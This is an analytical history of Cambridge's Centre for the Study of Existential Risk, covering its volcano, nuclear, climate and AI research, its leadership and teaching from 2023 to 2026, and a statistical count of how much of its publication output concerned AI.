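In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argued that a moderate eruption could now cause a global catastrophe, because people had built so much of the world's essential infrastructure near active volcanoes. Experts on volcanic risk had usually assumed that only the very largest eruptions could do so. Huw Price had left volcanoes out when he described the centre's subject in its first years, since he was interested in catastrophes that would be humanity's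 own fault, but on this account a volcanic catastrophe could be partly humanity's fault too.

"Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions" (2021) classed eruptions rated 3 to 6 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, which runs from 0 to 8, as moderate. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines rated 6 and caused economic losses of about $740 million in 2021 prices. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland rated only 4 and was about a hundred times smaller, but it cost the world economy $5 billion because its ash drifted over Europe and closed the airspace.

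Mani and her co-authors identified seven "pinch points" where important systems run close to volcanoes. One is the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, which at least 17 submarine cables pass through. An earthquake there in 2006 triggered underwater landslides that cut nine cables, and eleven ships took 49 days to repair them. A volcano could set off similar landslides. Another is the Strait of Malacca, near Indonesia's volcanoes, which carries about 40% of global trade. A third is northern Taiwan, which has a volcanic complex and the manufacturer of more than 90% of the most advanced computer chips. The other four are the Mediterranean, the North Atlantic air routes, the area around Mount Paektu on the border between China and North Korea, and the north-west coast of the United States.

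Mani and colleagues make a good case that an eruption's location can matter more than its size. Their case that a moderate eruption could be a global catastrophe is weaker. They cite a model in which an eruption of Mount Rainier, near Seattle, causes economic losses of up to $7.63 trillion over five years. That is less than 2% of world output over the same period, and the modelled eruption is at the very top of the moderate range. Nothing in the paper suggests ten million deaths, the lowest threshold in common use for a global catastrophe. Mani and colleagues used a looser definition, which requires only serious damage to human welfare around the world.

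Crops are at greater risk from large eruptions, which throw sulphur high into the atmosphere and cool the planet. In "Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare", published in *Nature* in August 2022, Mani and Mike Cassidy of the University of Birmingham put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years at one in six. They based this on traces of sulphur in ancient ice, which suggest that eruptions of this size happen about once every 625 years, twice as often as scientists had thought. An asteroid a kilometre wide would have similar effects on the climate. According to the University of Cambridge, such an impact is hundreds of times less likely, but governments spend far more on preventing it.

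The last magnitude 7 eruption was at Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815. It killed an estimated 100,000 people locally, and the cold summer that followed brought crop failures, famine and epidemics. Civilisation survived, which suggests that another such eruption would be a global disaster but not an existential one. Mani and Cassidy argued that the shock could spread further today because the world has eight times as many people and more than forty times as much trade. But trade can also bring food to places where harvests have failed, so it is hard to say whether the modern world is more vulnerable overall.

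Researchers know the locations of only a handful of the 97 largest eruptions of the past 60,000 years. Since 1950, only 27% of eruptions have had a seismometer nearby, and only a third of those data have reached the global database. Mani and Cassidy wanted better monitoring, including a dedicated satellite, and more education for people at risk. They also wanted research on countering the particles from a huge eruption and on manipulating the magma under a volcano, which Mani admitted might seem inconceivable.

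The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation known mainly for its concern about AI, singled out this article on volcanoes and *Climate Endgame* for praise from the 24 publications that CSER produced in 2022 (*University of Cambridge*, 2023).

### A nuclear specialist arrives

In 2019 and early 2020, CSER's nuclear work consisted mostly of events and meetings with outsiders. Zia Mian of Princeton and Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* gave public lectures, Rhodes attended a workshop on disarmament, and CSER's researchers met a former American diplomat who chaired the board of the Arms Control Association. Browne, a CSER affiliate, was also vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

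Paul Ingram joined CSER in late 2021 as an academic programme manager, to help coordinate research on all its subjects. He had been a peace activist in the 1990s and then spent twelve years running the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank that works on nuclear disarmament.

Ingram (2021), in *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy*, described a method for countries without nuclear weapons to influence those that have them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers had agreed to work towards disarmament, but progress had stalled. Ingram thought that outraged speeches only made them more stubborn, and that in the end nobody else could disarm them. His method has five steps:

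1. Governments agree on a long-term vision, which can be radical.
2. They study the situation as it is, including the reasons why the nuclear powers want their weapons.
3. They propose modest measures and invite the nuclear powers to improve them.
4. The nuclear powers take a small step.
5. Everyone reviews the result and the process starts again.

The idea grew out of Ingram's work on promises by nuclear powers not to use their weapons against countries that have none. Most of these promises have exceptions, and he had suggested that governments could first narrow the exceptions and later drop them. Ingram argued that campaigners can accept that other people think differently without giving up their own views. This was his response to the possible criticism that his approach asks them to compromise too much.

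Sixteen countries, including Sweden, Germany, Japan and Indonesia, adopted the approach through a group called the Stockholm Initiative. Ingram reported that some nuclear powers had responded warmly, but he also acknowledged setbacks. Britain, which many considered the most progressive nuclear power, had raised the limit on its arsenal in March 2021. CSER can claim little credit for the approach, because Ingram and his colleagues at BASIC developed it with Swedish diplomats in 2018 and 2019, before he came to Cambridge, and BASIC published the report.

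Russia invaded Ukraine two months after the report came out. Within days Ingram had written an article for the newspaper *Metro*, and he later discussed the risk of nuclear war on several television channels, as described in CSER's *Paul Ingram responds to Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2022). According to the Future of Life Institute, CSER also advised governments and international organisations that year on the nuclear risks of the invasion, but the Institute does not describe the advice or name its recipients.

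### What the public knew about nuclear winter

The war led to CSER's most substantial nuclear research of the period, although the results came out just after "A Science of Global Risk" ended. For *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) surveyed 3,000 people in January 2023, half in Britain and half in the United States. He wanted to know whether learning about nuclear winter, the cooling and famine that could follow a nuclear war, would make people less willing to support a nuclear strike.

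Half of the participants in each country spent a minute looking at two infographics that summarised a 2022 study, which estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years. Scientists still disagree about the size of the effect, and Ingram told the participants so. All the participants then read an invented news story in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and said how they would want their government to respond.

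Only 3.2% of British participants and 7.5% of Americans claimed a good understanding of nuclear winter from recent media or culture, and slightly more in both countries remembered the debates of the 1980s. Fewer than one in five supported a nuclear strike on Russia, while large majorities wanted sanctions.

| Group of 750 | Supported a nuclear strike without the infographics | Supported it after seeing them |
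|---|---|---|
| Britain | 157 | 135 |
| United States | 158 | 131 |

Support was slightly lower among those who had seen the infographics. Ingram describes his main findings as statistically significant, but a simple comparison of these proportions supports that claim only for the two countries together, not for either one alone. Among Democratic voters, there were 96 supporters without the infographics and 66 with them, a bigger difference than in the whole American sample, so the infographics seem not to have reduced support among other Americans. People may also think differently in a real crisis than when they answer questions about an imaginary war a minute after reading about famine.

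### No heading of its own

In January 2022 CSER's home page included news of Ingram's disarmament report. The page also listed the centre's research areas as biological risks, environmental risks, AI and the management of extreme technological risk in general. CSER had no separate research theme for nuclear weapons then, and its website menu still showed none in early 2025.

CSER does not explain the omission on its website. Its earlier commentary on cyberattacks suggests one reason, that the risk had been steady for decades and other institutions were already dealing with it. After February 2022 it was no longer convincing to call the risk steady. Other institutions were also dealing with climate change, which Kemp and Rhodes had put in the same group of relatively well-regulated risks, yet the environment had a theme throughout.

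More likely, the themes followed the centre's researchers and grants. Two of the headings on the later menu, "Managing Extreme Technological Risks" and "A Science of Global Risk", are the names of projects that the Templeton foundation paid for. By 2021 several researchers had posts that let them work on climate, finance or food. There is no equivalent post for nuclear weapons in CSER's reports from these years, and the centre's one nuclear specialist was employed to manage research programmes.

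CSER's nuclear work also looks smaller than it was because it had no heading of its own. Volcanoes had no heading either, but they fit easily under the environment. Work on nuclear weapons was harder to place. Hacking and machine learning belonged with AI, and nuclear winter belonged with the environment, but disarmament diplomacy fit none of the listed themes.

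## 2023 to 2026: new directors and a new place in the university

For its first eleven years, CSER was funded mainly by grants and had no degree course of its own. In November 2023 it joined the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), directed by Stephen Cave, the CFI philosopher who had written with Ó hÉigeartaigh about AI races.

The Institute for Technology and Humanity described itself as an umbrella under which its three centres would remain separate and continue in their own areas, though it hoped that sharing a location would lead them to collaborate more. At the launch, the University of Cambridge announced major strands of research on lessons from Covid-19, misuses of generative AI and "emotion-enhanced" AI. CSER had an obvious part to play in the first two. CSER's own account of the launch, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023), highlighted nuclear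 war, pandemics, climate change and volcanoes and mentioned AI only briefly, so the centre does not seem to have thought it was joining an AI institute.

ITH affected CSER mainly by giving it a way into teaching. Like Cambridge's faculties, the institute runs degrees and employs lecturers, whose posts need not end when a research grant does. Lectureships could therefore determine what CSER studies for much longer than its earlier projects, which had lasted three to five years.

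### Where the AI researchers went

Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's interim director until Matthew Connelly took the post in 2023. According to the announcement, *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*, Ó hÉigeartaigh was staying at CSER to concentrate on AI governance and safety. By January 2025, however, CSER listed him among its alumni, and the University of Cambridge's *Sean O'hEigeartaigh* gives his department as CFI. He still directs AI:FAR, which is nominally still a joint programme, and the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* describes him as a research affiliate of CSER. Much of his recent work has been on cooperation over AI governance with researchers in China.

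The same alumni list included John Burden, whom CSER had hired to work on AI safety, and Alexandru Marcoci, who had won a grant to test AI systems only the previous April. Researchers in other fields had left too, which suggests that CSER was not handing AI over to CFI. Luke Kemp, Ellen Quigley and Natalie Jones were also on the list, and CSER lost most of the previous period's climate research when they left. Paul Ingram, the nuclear specialist, had become an affiliate. Some of these departures probably happened because CSER's grant for posts in any field ended in August 2024.

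Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield remained, so CSER still had its own people working on AI. But the head of the joint programme, AI:FAR, now had his post at CFI, so the programme's name on a paper from these years is even weaker evidence than before that the work was CSER's.

### CFI as its grant ran out

CFI's funding was also time-limited. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price described the Leverhulme Trust's ten-year grant as the centre's core funding. CFI opened in October 2016, so the grant should have run out around October 2026. No renewal seems to have been announced.

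CFI, however, shows no sign of closing. It began teaching well before CSER did. When ITH launched, CFI's master's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year, with students from technology companies, city councils and the health service. CFI had also just started a second course, on the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. In October 2025 ITH announced two new assistant professors at CFI. Dorian Peters works on ethical design, and Lucius Caviola works on the social science of AI.

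CFI also got a new executive director, Rachel Adams, who had founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Cave stayed on as academic director and was also one of the institute's two co-directors. In July 2026 the institute still listed CFI as one of its three centres and had news of its members at a European Union scientific panel.

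Fees and university posts probably now cover part of what the grant used to pay for. If so, Cambridge will keep a centre devoted to AI even if the trust gives it no more money, and CSER will continue to share the subject with a larger centre.

### A historian of doomsday

Matthew Connelly became CSER's director in July 2023, in a five-year post funded by the Future of Life Institute. He came from Columbia University, where he was a professor of international and global history. From 2009 to 2013 he had run a research programme on planetary threats, which covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change (CSER, 2023). Martin Rees welcomed him as someone who could stimulate the centre's "wide-ranging work".

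Before he became CSER's director, Connelly wrote *Fatal Misconception* (2008), a critical history of the campaign to stop the "population explosion". He had therefore already studied the panic that Burgess and colleagues cited against *Climate Endgame* as an example of the harm that frightening forecasts can do.

At CSER, Connelly planned a history of the end of the world in four parts, based on the four horsemen of the apocalypse. The parts were to cover nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and apocalyptic movements, whose members want the world to end because they expect a better one to follow. AI did not have its own part. Connelly thought the world was closer to nuclear war than at any time since the end of the Cold War.

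Connelly came to AI through his work on secrecy, the subject of a book he had just published. He argued that people developing AI could learn from the early years of nuclear weapons, but that governments still keep too much of that history classified. He also considered using machine learning to search declassified documents. He wanted to test the "mosaic theory", the idea that millions of harmless scraps of information can together reveal the larger picture. Governments use that theory to justify keeping the scraps secret, so the result would matter to anyone studying weapons programmes from outside.

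Another historian, Yuval Harari, joined as a research fellow in March 2024. Connelly was still director in January 2025, but he served less than two years of his five-year term. The lasting result of his tenure is probably the master's course, which the centre planned and staffed under him.

### A political scientist of nuclear war

S. M. Amadae took over as director in March 2025. She holds a tenured post in political science at the University of Helsinki and had been a CSER affiliate. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* lists her subjects as nuclear war and security, climate change and collective action, and AI's effect on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks.

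Jaan Tallinn had feared that a machine more intelligent than people might kill them, but Amadae is more concerned that digital technology will leave people less able to manage the dangers they already face. She is finishing a book on "computational tyranny", her term for the way digital media increasingly envelop human communication and social life. Her concern is closer to CSER's earlier work on epistemic security than to Tallinn's 2012 lecture.

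Amadae's climate work is about the collective action problem. Every country gains if the others cut their emissions, but each bears the cost of its own cuts, so each has a reason to wait. In Finland she led part of a €2.75 million European project. Its premise was that ordinary money accounts for rival goods, which one person uses up at another's expense, but not for benefits that spread to everyone. Her team built a community cryptocurrency to record these wider benefits when shoppers choose sustainable food.

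Two months after she arrived, CSER (2025) advertised for an assistant to work with her three days a week for twelve months on how AI affects the governance of catastrophic risk, and on nuclear war and security. The advertisement did not mention climate. One short, part-time post is weak evidence of the centre's priorities, but it fits her other work as director. According to C2D3, the centre's 2026 conference also focused on governance.

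### A master's course and its lecturers

The MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience took its first students in October 2025. CSER describes it as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. During the one-year course, students learn the field's methods, carry out their own study and take part in a group foresight exercise. They also study policymaking, for which CSER's *About the Mphil* lists AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear policy as examples. CSER also teaches them to recognise irresponsible research, and to construct and take apart "engaging narratives" about global risk.

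Cambridge advertised two assistant professorships to design the course and do most of the teaching. The range of subjects was very wide. University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024) grouped them under four headings:

- new technologies, with AI, biotechnology and geoengineering as examples
- the breakdown of global systems, such as the climate or food supply
- natural disasters on a global scale, including asteroids and space weather
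- international security, including nuclear weapons

AI was thus one example under one of four headings, but one of the two jobs went to an AI specialist. Marcoci, who had been on the centre's alumni list, returned to a post "with a focus on Artificial Intelligence" and studies how the technology affects social and democratic institutions. The other job went to Charlotte Hammer, a former research affiliate who works on health security and the epidemiology of infectious diseases. Both already knew the centre, which suggests continuity more than a new direction. The appointments also gave AI and biology a stronger position than climate or nuclear weapons, which had no comparable posts.

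CSER's *Assistant Professor x 2 (Fixed Term)* (2024) promised funding for the two lectureships for only four years, one year less than CSER had secured in 2019. After three years, the university would review whether the course was "sustainable" and might then make the posts permanent. If the course succeeds, AI and infectious disease may have a place at CSER for decades. In the meantime, CSER has to attract enough students, which puts a pressure on its choice of subjects that it did not face when it only did research.

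The centre was recruiting again throughout 2026. For a third lectureship, it sought someone who would either bring a new area to CSER or fit well with an existing one, which left the post open to candidates from almost any area (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*). The table lists this post with the others.

| Post | Subject | Money available |
|---|---|---|
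| Assistant professor (Hammer) | Health security and infectious disease | Four years |
| Assistant professor (Marcoci) | AI | Four years |
| Assistant professor, advertised for 2026 | Open | Three years |
| Research assistant or associate | Links between research and policy | August 2026 to July 2029 |
| Research associate | Environmental risk | To September 2028 |
| Teaching associate | Global risks in general | Three years from November 2026 |

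The policy post is with Marcoci but has little to do with AI. CSER (2026) describes it as part of Evidence Exchange, a national programme to help public servants find and use research, and the person appointed will work mainly with local authorities. Marcoci, the centre's new AI lecturer, therefore also runs cross-cutting work, much as Avin did before him. The environmental post is for a scientist or economist who wants to study the global effects of environmental damage (University of Cambridge, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, 2026). It partly replaces the climate researchers who had left.

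CSER now has its own doctoral students. Students on the University of Cambridge's PhD in Global Risk and Resilience agree on a topic with the centre, so some of CSER's future research will depend on what applicants want to study.

### AI: tests, chips and universities

CSER's AI work in early 2024 continued its long interest in measurement. In February, Burden, José Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues presented a "Measurement Layout Framework" for evaluating AI systems. In April, CSER announced Marcoci's grant from an Open Philanthropy programme for testing AI agents on "consequential real-world tasks". An agent is a system that carries out a job in several steps instead of just answering a question, and exam scores may be a poor measure of how well it does that.

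In March 2024 CSER also published an item on the role computing power ("compute") can play in governing AI. Regulators find the idea attractive because the most advanced systems need large numbers of specialised chips, which a government can count and track much more easily than it can track an algorithm.

The most recent AI paper on CSER's home page in the spring of 2026 had less to do with catastrophe. It used horizon scanning, a method for which CSER is well known, to identify fourteen AI issues that might transform universities. Judging by its title, it would fail the test that CSER wrote for its bibliography, as the waterbird paper would have. Including it in a count of AI publications would overstate how much CSER writes about risk from AI.

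### Biology, with AI in it

*A Labour of Harm*, which CSER listed on 13 March 2026, is about AI and the acquisition of biological weapons. Its topic follows directly from CSER's 2021 anniversary panel, where Lalitha Sundaram said that lone bioterrorists might become a serious danger within ten to twenty years. The chatbots that appeared a year later gave people a new reason to ask how soon that might happen.

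The paper belongs in two categories. CSER seems to have put it under biology. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, saved a copy of the centre's home page that month, and the stock picture beside the paper has the file name "Biorisk". Someone counting by title would be just as likely to call it AI.

Other biological work was more conventional. An April 2024 editorial argued in its title that applied epidemiology "needs to go home" from "the field". The departures had weakened biology less than climate research, because Hammer had been appointed and Sundaram and Freya Jephcott were on the staff in early 2025.

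### Volcanoes and a temporary 1.5°C

CSER's volcano research began to focus on people living near volcanoes. Its 2021 study of moderate eruptions had been about undersea cables and shipping lanes. In February 2024 the centre published work on how people resettled in Goma, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, after an eruption. STORM, short for "stay-or-relocate model", followed two years later. It simulates who leaves home during an eruption with several phases.

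STORM is an agent-based model: it simulates many separate people or households, each with rules for deciding what to do, so that researchers can see how the population as a whole behaves. This suits evacuation, because one family's decision to leave may depend on what its neighbours do, and an average would hide that. But STORM models a local disaster, and drawing conclusions about a global one from it is at least as big a step as it was in the 2021 paper.

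The climate publication of February 2026 reviewed how overshooting 1.5°C of warming would affect "tipping elements", which are parts of the Earth system, such as ice sheets, that may change abruptly or irreversibly beyond some threshold. In an overshoot, the temperature passes the limit and later comes back down, perhaps because people remove carbon dioxide from the air. If an ice sheet begins to collapse during the overshoot, cooling the planet again may not stop the collapse.

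Kemp and his co-authors had complained in *Climate Endgame* that scientists were paying too much attention to warming of 2°C and below. Research on overshoot partly answers that complaint, because researchers are looking for severe consequences at those temperatures.

### Nuclear weapons get a textbook

Before Amadae arrived, CSER's AI specialists sometimes made its public comments on nuclear weapons. When *Oppenheimer* won the Oscar for best picture in 2024, one of them, Belfield, discussed in Vox how the film treats the nuclear threat.

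In February 2026 CSER launched a free textbook and an online course, *Nuclear Weapons, Planetary Risks, and Human Consequences*, which Amadae developed with colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki. It covers alliances, the danger of cyberattacks on warhead facilities and the case for more democratic debate. Amadae wants citizens to understand the weapons well enough to demand openness about them. She said she also wrote it because a generation of arms control experts has died and somebody has to pass on what they knew.

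In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae argues that a new arms race has begun. The United States, Russia and China have been upgrading their weapons and command systems, and politicians in South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Japan have started to debate whether to stay non-nuclear. She adds that a leader with perhaps fifteen minutes to respond to an attack might defer to an AI system, and that some such systems tend to favour rapid escalation.

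Her most contentious claim is that Britain is in the "driver's seat" of nuclear proliferation in Europe because it has reacquired American B61-12 bombs, possibly in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France seems at least as strong a candidate for that role, since President Macron announced an expansion of its nuclear arsenal the same year.

CSER has also hosted speakers with different views. Christopher Ford, who was responsible for non-proliferation policy in Donald Trump's first administration, spoke at a public seminar with Amadae and Ingram on the panel. In the University of Cambridge's abstract, *Strategic Stability and Management of Catastrophic Risk in a Highly Competitive World*, he argues that nuclear deterrence will last for the foreseeable future and makes war between great powers less likely. He still wants states to improve relations so that disarmament can resume, a position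 fairly close to Ingram's stepping stones.

### The themes in 2026

In May 2024 CSER's home page still listed the same four research areas as in January 2022, none of them devoted to nuclear weapons. The clearest list two years later is for the course, in the University of Cambridge's *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (July 2026), which names AI, geopolitics and nuclear risks, pandemics and health security, and disaster risk studies.

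In March 2026 CSER's home page used stock pictures to sort publications into biology, environment, systems and AI, and in June CSER referred applicants for its environmental post to earlier work on "global systemic and environmental risk". Nuclear weapons now have a heading in the teaching, and CSER has a director who specialises in them, but they apparently still have no heading in the research.

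## How much of the output was about AI

About 30% of the publications that CSER listed between May 2018 and August 2022 were about AI, based on a hand count of 100 items in nine of the progress reports that the centre published every few months. Of the other items, 31 were cross-cutting, 27.5 were about the environment and natural hazards, 11 were about biology, and 0.5 (half of one book chapter) was about nuclear weapons.

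AI was the most common risk in CSER's output, but only by a small margin, and more than two thirds of the output was about something else. Some of the counting rules could reasonably have been different, and changing a few of them would change the result a lot.

### The sorting rules

Every book, chapter, paper, report or submission to a government in CSER's lists counts as one item, regardless of its length or how many of its authors worked elsewhere. When CSER's people edited a journal issue, only their introduction counts.

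This report classifies each item by its title and abstract, not by its author's usual field. Two items that others might count as AI are therefore listed under cross-cutting work: Liu and Price's paper on deliberation, and a report by Karina Vold and Jess Whittlestone on privacy and personalised targeting. Counting them as AI would raise the AI share by two percentage points.

The environmental category includes climate, food, farming, wildlife, and natural hazards from earthquakes to asteroids. An item about AI and one other risk counts half towards each. The cross-cutting category includes everything else, mostly philosophy or general research on catastrophe, but also a model of the Roman Empire's army and coinage (CSER listed it in early 2020) and a report on business school rankings.

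Of the 100 publications, 27 are about AI alone and six are about AI and something else. If each of those six counts as half, the AI share is 30%.

| Period | Items | AI alone | AI and another risk | Biology | Environment and natural hazards | Cross-cutting | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017–May 2018 | 18 | | | | | | |
| May–Oct 2018 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% |
| Nov 2018–Apr 2019 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 30% |
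| Apr–Sept 2019 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 28% |
| Sept 2019–Feb 2020 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 17% |
| Feb–May 2020 | | | | | | | |
| May–Sept 2020 | 16 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 41% |
| Oct 2020–Apr 2021 | | | | | | | |
| May–Sept 2021 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 29% |
| Sept–Dec 2021 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| Jan–Mar 2022 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 17% |
| Apr–Aug 2022 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 40% |
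| Sept 2022–Dec 2026 | | | | | | | |
| **Total counted** | **100** | **27** | **6** | **10** | **26** | **31** | **30%** |

Nuclear weapons have no column because not one of the 100 items was about them alone.

The gaps in the count are periods without an itemised list of publications. CSER's *Six Month Report Nov 2017* reports seventeen papers and a book but gives the subjects of only the most prominent: environmental governance, the malicious use of AI, and bioengineering. The count therefore excludes *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, CSER's best-known publication on AI.

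The lists are not perfect. In 2019 CSER published a policy report on how governments can understand global catastrophic risks and described it at length, but left it off that autumn's list of publications. Two versions of CSER's report for the summer of 2020 also disagree. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* has sixteen items, while the highlights in *Four Month Report June September 2020* add up to fifteen, apparently because they omit a briefing note on AI and Covid-19. The table uses the sixteen-item version.

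The sorting is less precise from 2021, because the summaries describe each paper only by a phrase such as "AI benchmarks" or "zoonosis". They also give no subjects for most policy reports. There were ten policy reports between May and December 2021, and the ones CSER described that autumn were on dual-use research and on investors. If none of the ten was about AI, including them would reduce the AI share for those months from 34% to 23%.

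The count may also include one or two duplicates. A late 2021 paper on the transformative potential of AI is probably the journal version of a 2019 report by the same two authors, and "future foods" appears in two consecutive lists. Removing both possible duplicates would leave AI's overall share at 30%.

For 2022, at least, an outside source, the Future of Life Institute, gives a total of 24 publications. CSER's lists up to August contain 19, so about five more must have appeared in the autumn. AI's share for the whole year was between 23%, if none of those were about AI, and 44%, if all of them were.

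The data for later years are fragmentary. CSER's news page had twelve headlines between late January and mid-March 2024. Two were about AI, and a third was about AI and nuclear conflict. That is 21% by the same rules, but the figure doesn't belong in the table because the page mixes research with podcasts and a prize.

### Papers that two centres can claim

AI's share of CSER's output depends heavily on whether joint work with CFI counts as CSER's. Suppose that in a hypothetical year CSER publishes 25 papers and 10 are about AI, a share of 40%. If six of those ten count as CFI's instead, they drop out of both the total and the AI papers, and the share falls to 4 in 19, or 21%, even though nobody at CSER has changed what they work on.

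The same is largely true of the real figures. The first four lists in the table name the authors, and seven of their 43 items have an author who held a post at CFI (Stephen Cave, Huw Price or Jess Whittlestone). Five of the seven are about AI, including the paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on near-term and long-term concerns, which CSER listed in April 2019. Without the seven, the AI share for May 2018 to February 2020 falls from 24% to 15%.

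Leaving out the joint programme, AI:FAR, would have a larger effect. *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work (EAB talk)*, Matthijs Maas's insider account of the centre from spring 2022, treats AI:FAR simply as the CSER team he belonged to. Six of the seven papers on AI alone that CSER listed for May to December 2021 seem to match work he attributes to that team. Without those six, the AI share for these months drops from 34% to 9%.

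It seems fairest to count a joint paper in full for CSER, since Maas, John Burden and Haydn Belfield all worked there and the centre reported their papers as its own. Adding CFI's papers to that total would count the joint papers twice. Papers from AI:FAR are not necessarily about AI, as its *Academic papers* includes one on the lessons of Covid-19 for governing global catastrophic risks.

### Papers about two risks

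Only six items combine AI with another of the risks. One is Shahar Avin and Sonja Amadae's chapter on machine learning and nuclear weapons, two are about using AI against Covid-19, and three are about AI in farming or the food supply. AI's total share would be 33% if all six counted fully as AI and 27% if none did.

The effect can be much larger in a single list. Three of the six date from the summer of 2020, when the AI share was 31% without them and 50% with them. The 41% in the table is a compromise between the two.

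Even a half count may be too high for some of these papers. The AI share is supposed to measure work on risks from AI, but the 2020 study of food supply chains was about where AI could make them less vulnerable to dangers like crop disease.

A stricter test, such as the TERRA bibliography's requirement that a publication deal explicitly with catastrophic risk, would shrink every category. Judging by titles and abstracts, about ten of the 43 items up to February 2020 clearly pass, and all ten are cross-cutting. The chapter on nuclear weapons and the report on transformative AI are borderline. By that standard CSER hardly wrote about risk from AI in those two years, which is hard to believe. The test probably favours generalists, because people who study a particular danger tend to write about "safety" or "misuse" rather than "catastrophe".

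### How much the differences between periods mean

The AI share in the table varies between 17% and 41%, but most of this variation could be chance. A slow referee may delay a paper by a few months, and in a list of ten items one paper accounts for ten percentage points.

If each list is treated as a random sample of what CSER's researchers produced in those years, the usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* items is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 10 papers out of 25 are about AI, *p* is 0.4 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24/25), or 19 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 21% to 59%. With 4 papers out of 10, as in two of the lists, the margin is 30 points.

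The biggest jump between consecutive lists is from 17% in the winter of 2019–20 to 41% the following summer. The margin of error for that difference is about 32 points, so even this jump might be due to chance. For all 100 items together, the margin is 9 points, which puts the share about AI between 21% and 39%.

The AI share may have risen slowly. It was 24% in the four lists up to February 2020 and 34% in the five after it, but the margin of error for that difference is about 18 points. If the ten uncounted policy reports of 2021 were all on other subjects, the later share would be 29%, only slightly above the earlier one.

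The lists are meant to be complete rather than random samples, and their items are not independent. Adrian Currie wrote or co-wrote four of the twelve papers in the 2018 list, three of them cross-cutting, and then left for a job in Exeter. With so few researchers, one departure can change the figures more than the formula allows for, so the real margins are probably wider.

A count also gives every item the same weight. One reader of Maas's talk guessed that the most valuable work in it was worth at least a hundred times as much as the least valuable. Maas replied that he had no well-thought-out ranking.

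### Staff, meetings and influence

Counting people gives a slightly lower figure than counting papers. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* is an undated list of nineteen members, probably from 2022 or 2023. Four of them (21%) worked mainly on AI: Belfield, Burden, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Martina Kunz, who studied how international law applies to AI. The list leaves out Avin, and including him would make it five of twenty, or 25%. Neither figure differs enough from 30% to matter.

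The measures differ more for biology. Five people on the same list worked mainly on biological risks or their governance, slightly more than worked on AI, yet biology had little more than a third of AI's share of the publications. This is partly because several of the five were affiliates or visitors, and Catherine Rhodes had spent much of her time running the centre. Biologists and epidemiologists may also do more work that never becomes a paper. Freya Jephcott, for example, joined in 2020 to study epidemics that go unnoticed, and was also working in the field and advising on health emergencies with Médecins Sans Frontières and the World Health Organization.

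New staff are a less useful measure, because one or two people can change the result. Three of the six researchers CSER welcomed in the summer of 2020 (Burden, Maas and Whittlestone) worked on AI. But Whittlestone had already worked with the centre for more than a year, and CSER had announced Burden's post the winter before, so only Maas was a new addition to its plans.

AI looks most important in the expert workshops. CSER reported five between May and October 2018, and all five covered AI or machine learning, though one also covered nuclear weapons and another also covered foresight and existential risk in general. Only a quarter of the papers in the same report were about AI. Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh led three of the workshops between them, and Price and Liu led another, so the workshops may be a better guide to who liked to organise meetings than to CSER's priorities. In the summer of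 2019, AI was the subject of only four of the nine workshops that CSER listed under academic engagement.

AI's share of CSER's contact with policymakers falls in between. In the three reports from May 2018 to September 2019, about 11 of the 29 entries in the policy sections (38%) concern AI, compared with 27% of the publications. The gap is well within the margin of error, and CSER listed its advice on the European Union's AI guidelines twice. Still, a larger share for AI in CSER's policy work than in its research would not be surprising, because governments were writing their first AI rules and wanted advice.

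Influence is much harder to divide by subject. Maas pointed out that the British government's AI strategy mentioned the risk from general AI systems that do not share human aims, and that a cross-cutting national document on resilience mentioned CSER by name. He also warned that policy changes are difficult to trace to any one group, and that other organisations deserved much of the credit.

Four of the ten publications that CSER listed for April to August 2022 were about AI, and four were about the environment. But the centre reported that journalists were particularly interested in volcanoes, catastrophic climate change and the war in Ukraine.

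## Whether the AI share followed the money

Donors earmarked only about 5% of their known funding to CSER since 2015 for AI, although AI made up about 30% of the centre's publications. It therefore seems unlikely that donors simply commissioned the AI research. Subtler influence is harder to rule out, partly because many figures are missing. The known sums total $5.93 million, and several donors are known only from a letter of thanks.

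### The known grants

Almost three quarters of the known money came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. It gave $2,744,668 for the project on extreme technological risk, which ran from October 2015 to September 2018. After a gap of fourteen months, it gave another $1,606,435 for "A Science of Global Risk". Each project lasted three years, so its funding fell from about $915,000 a year to about $535,000. The foundation wanted CSER to study catastrophic risks as a class, and both times AI was only one of its examples.

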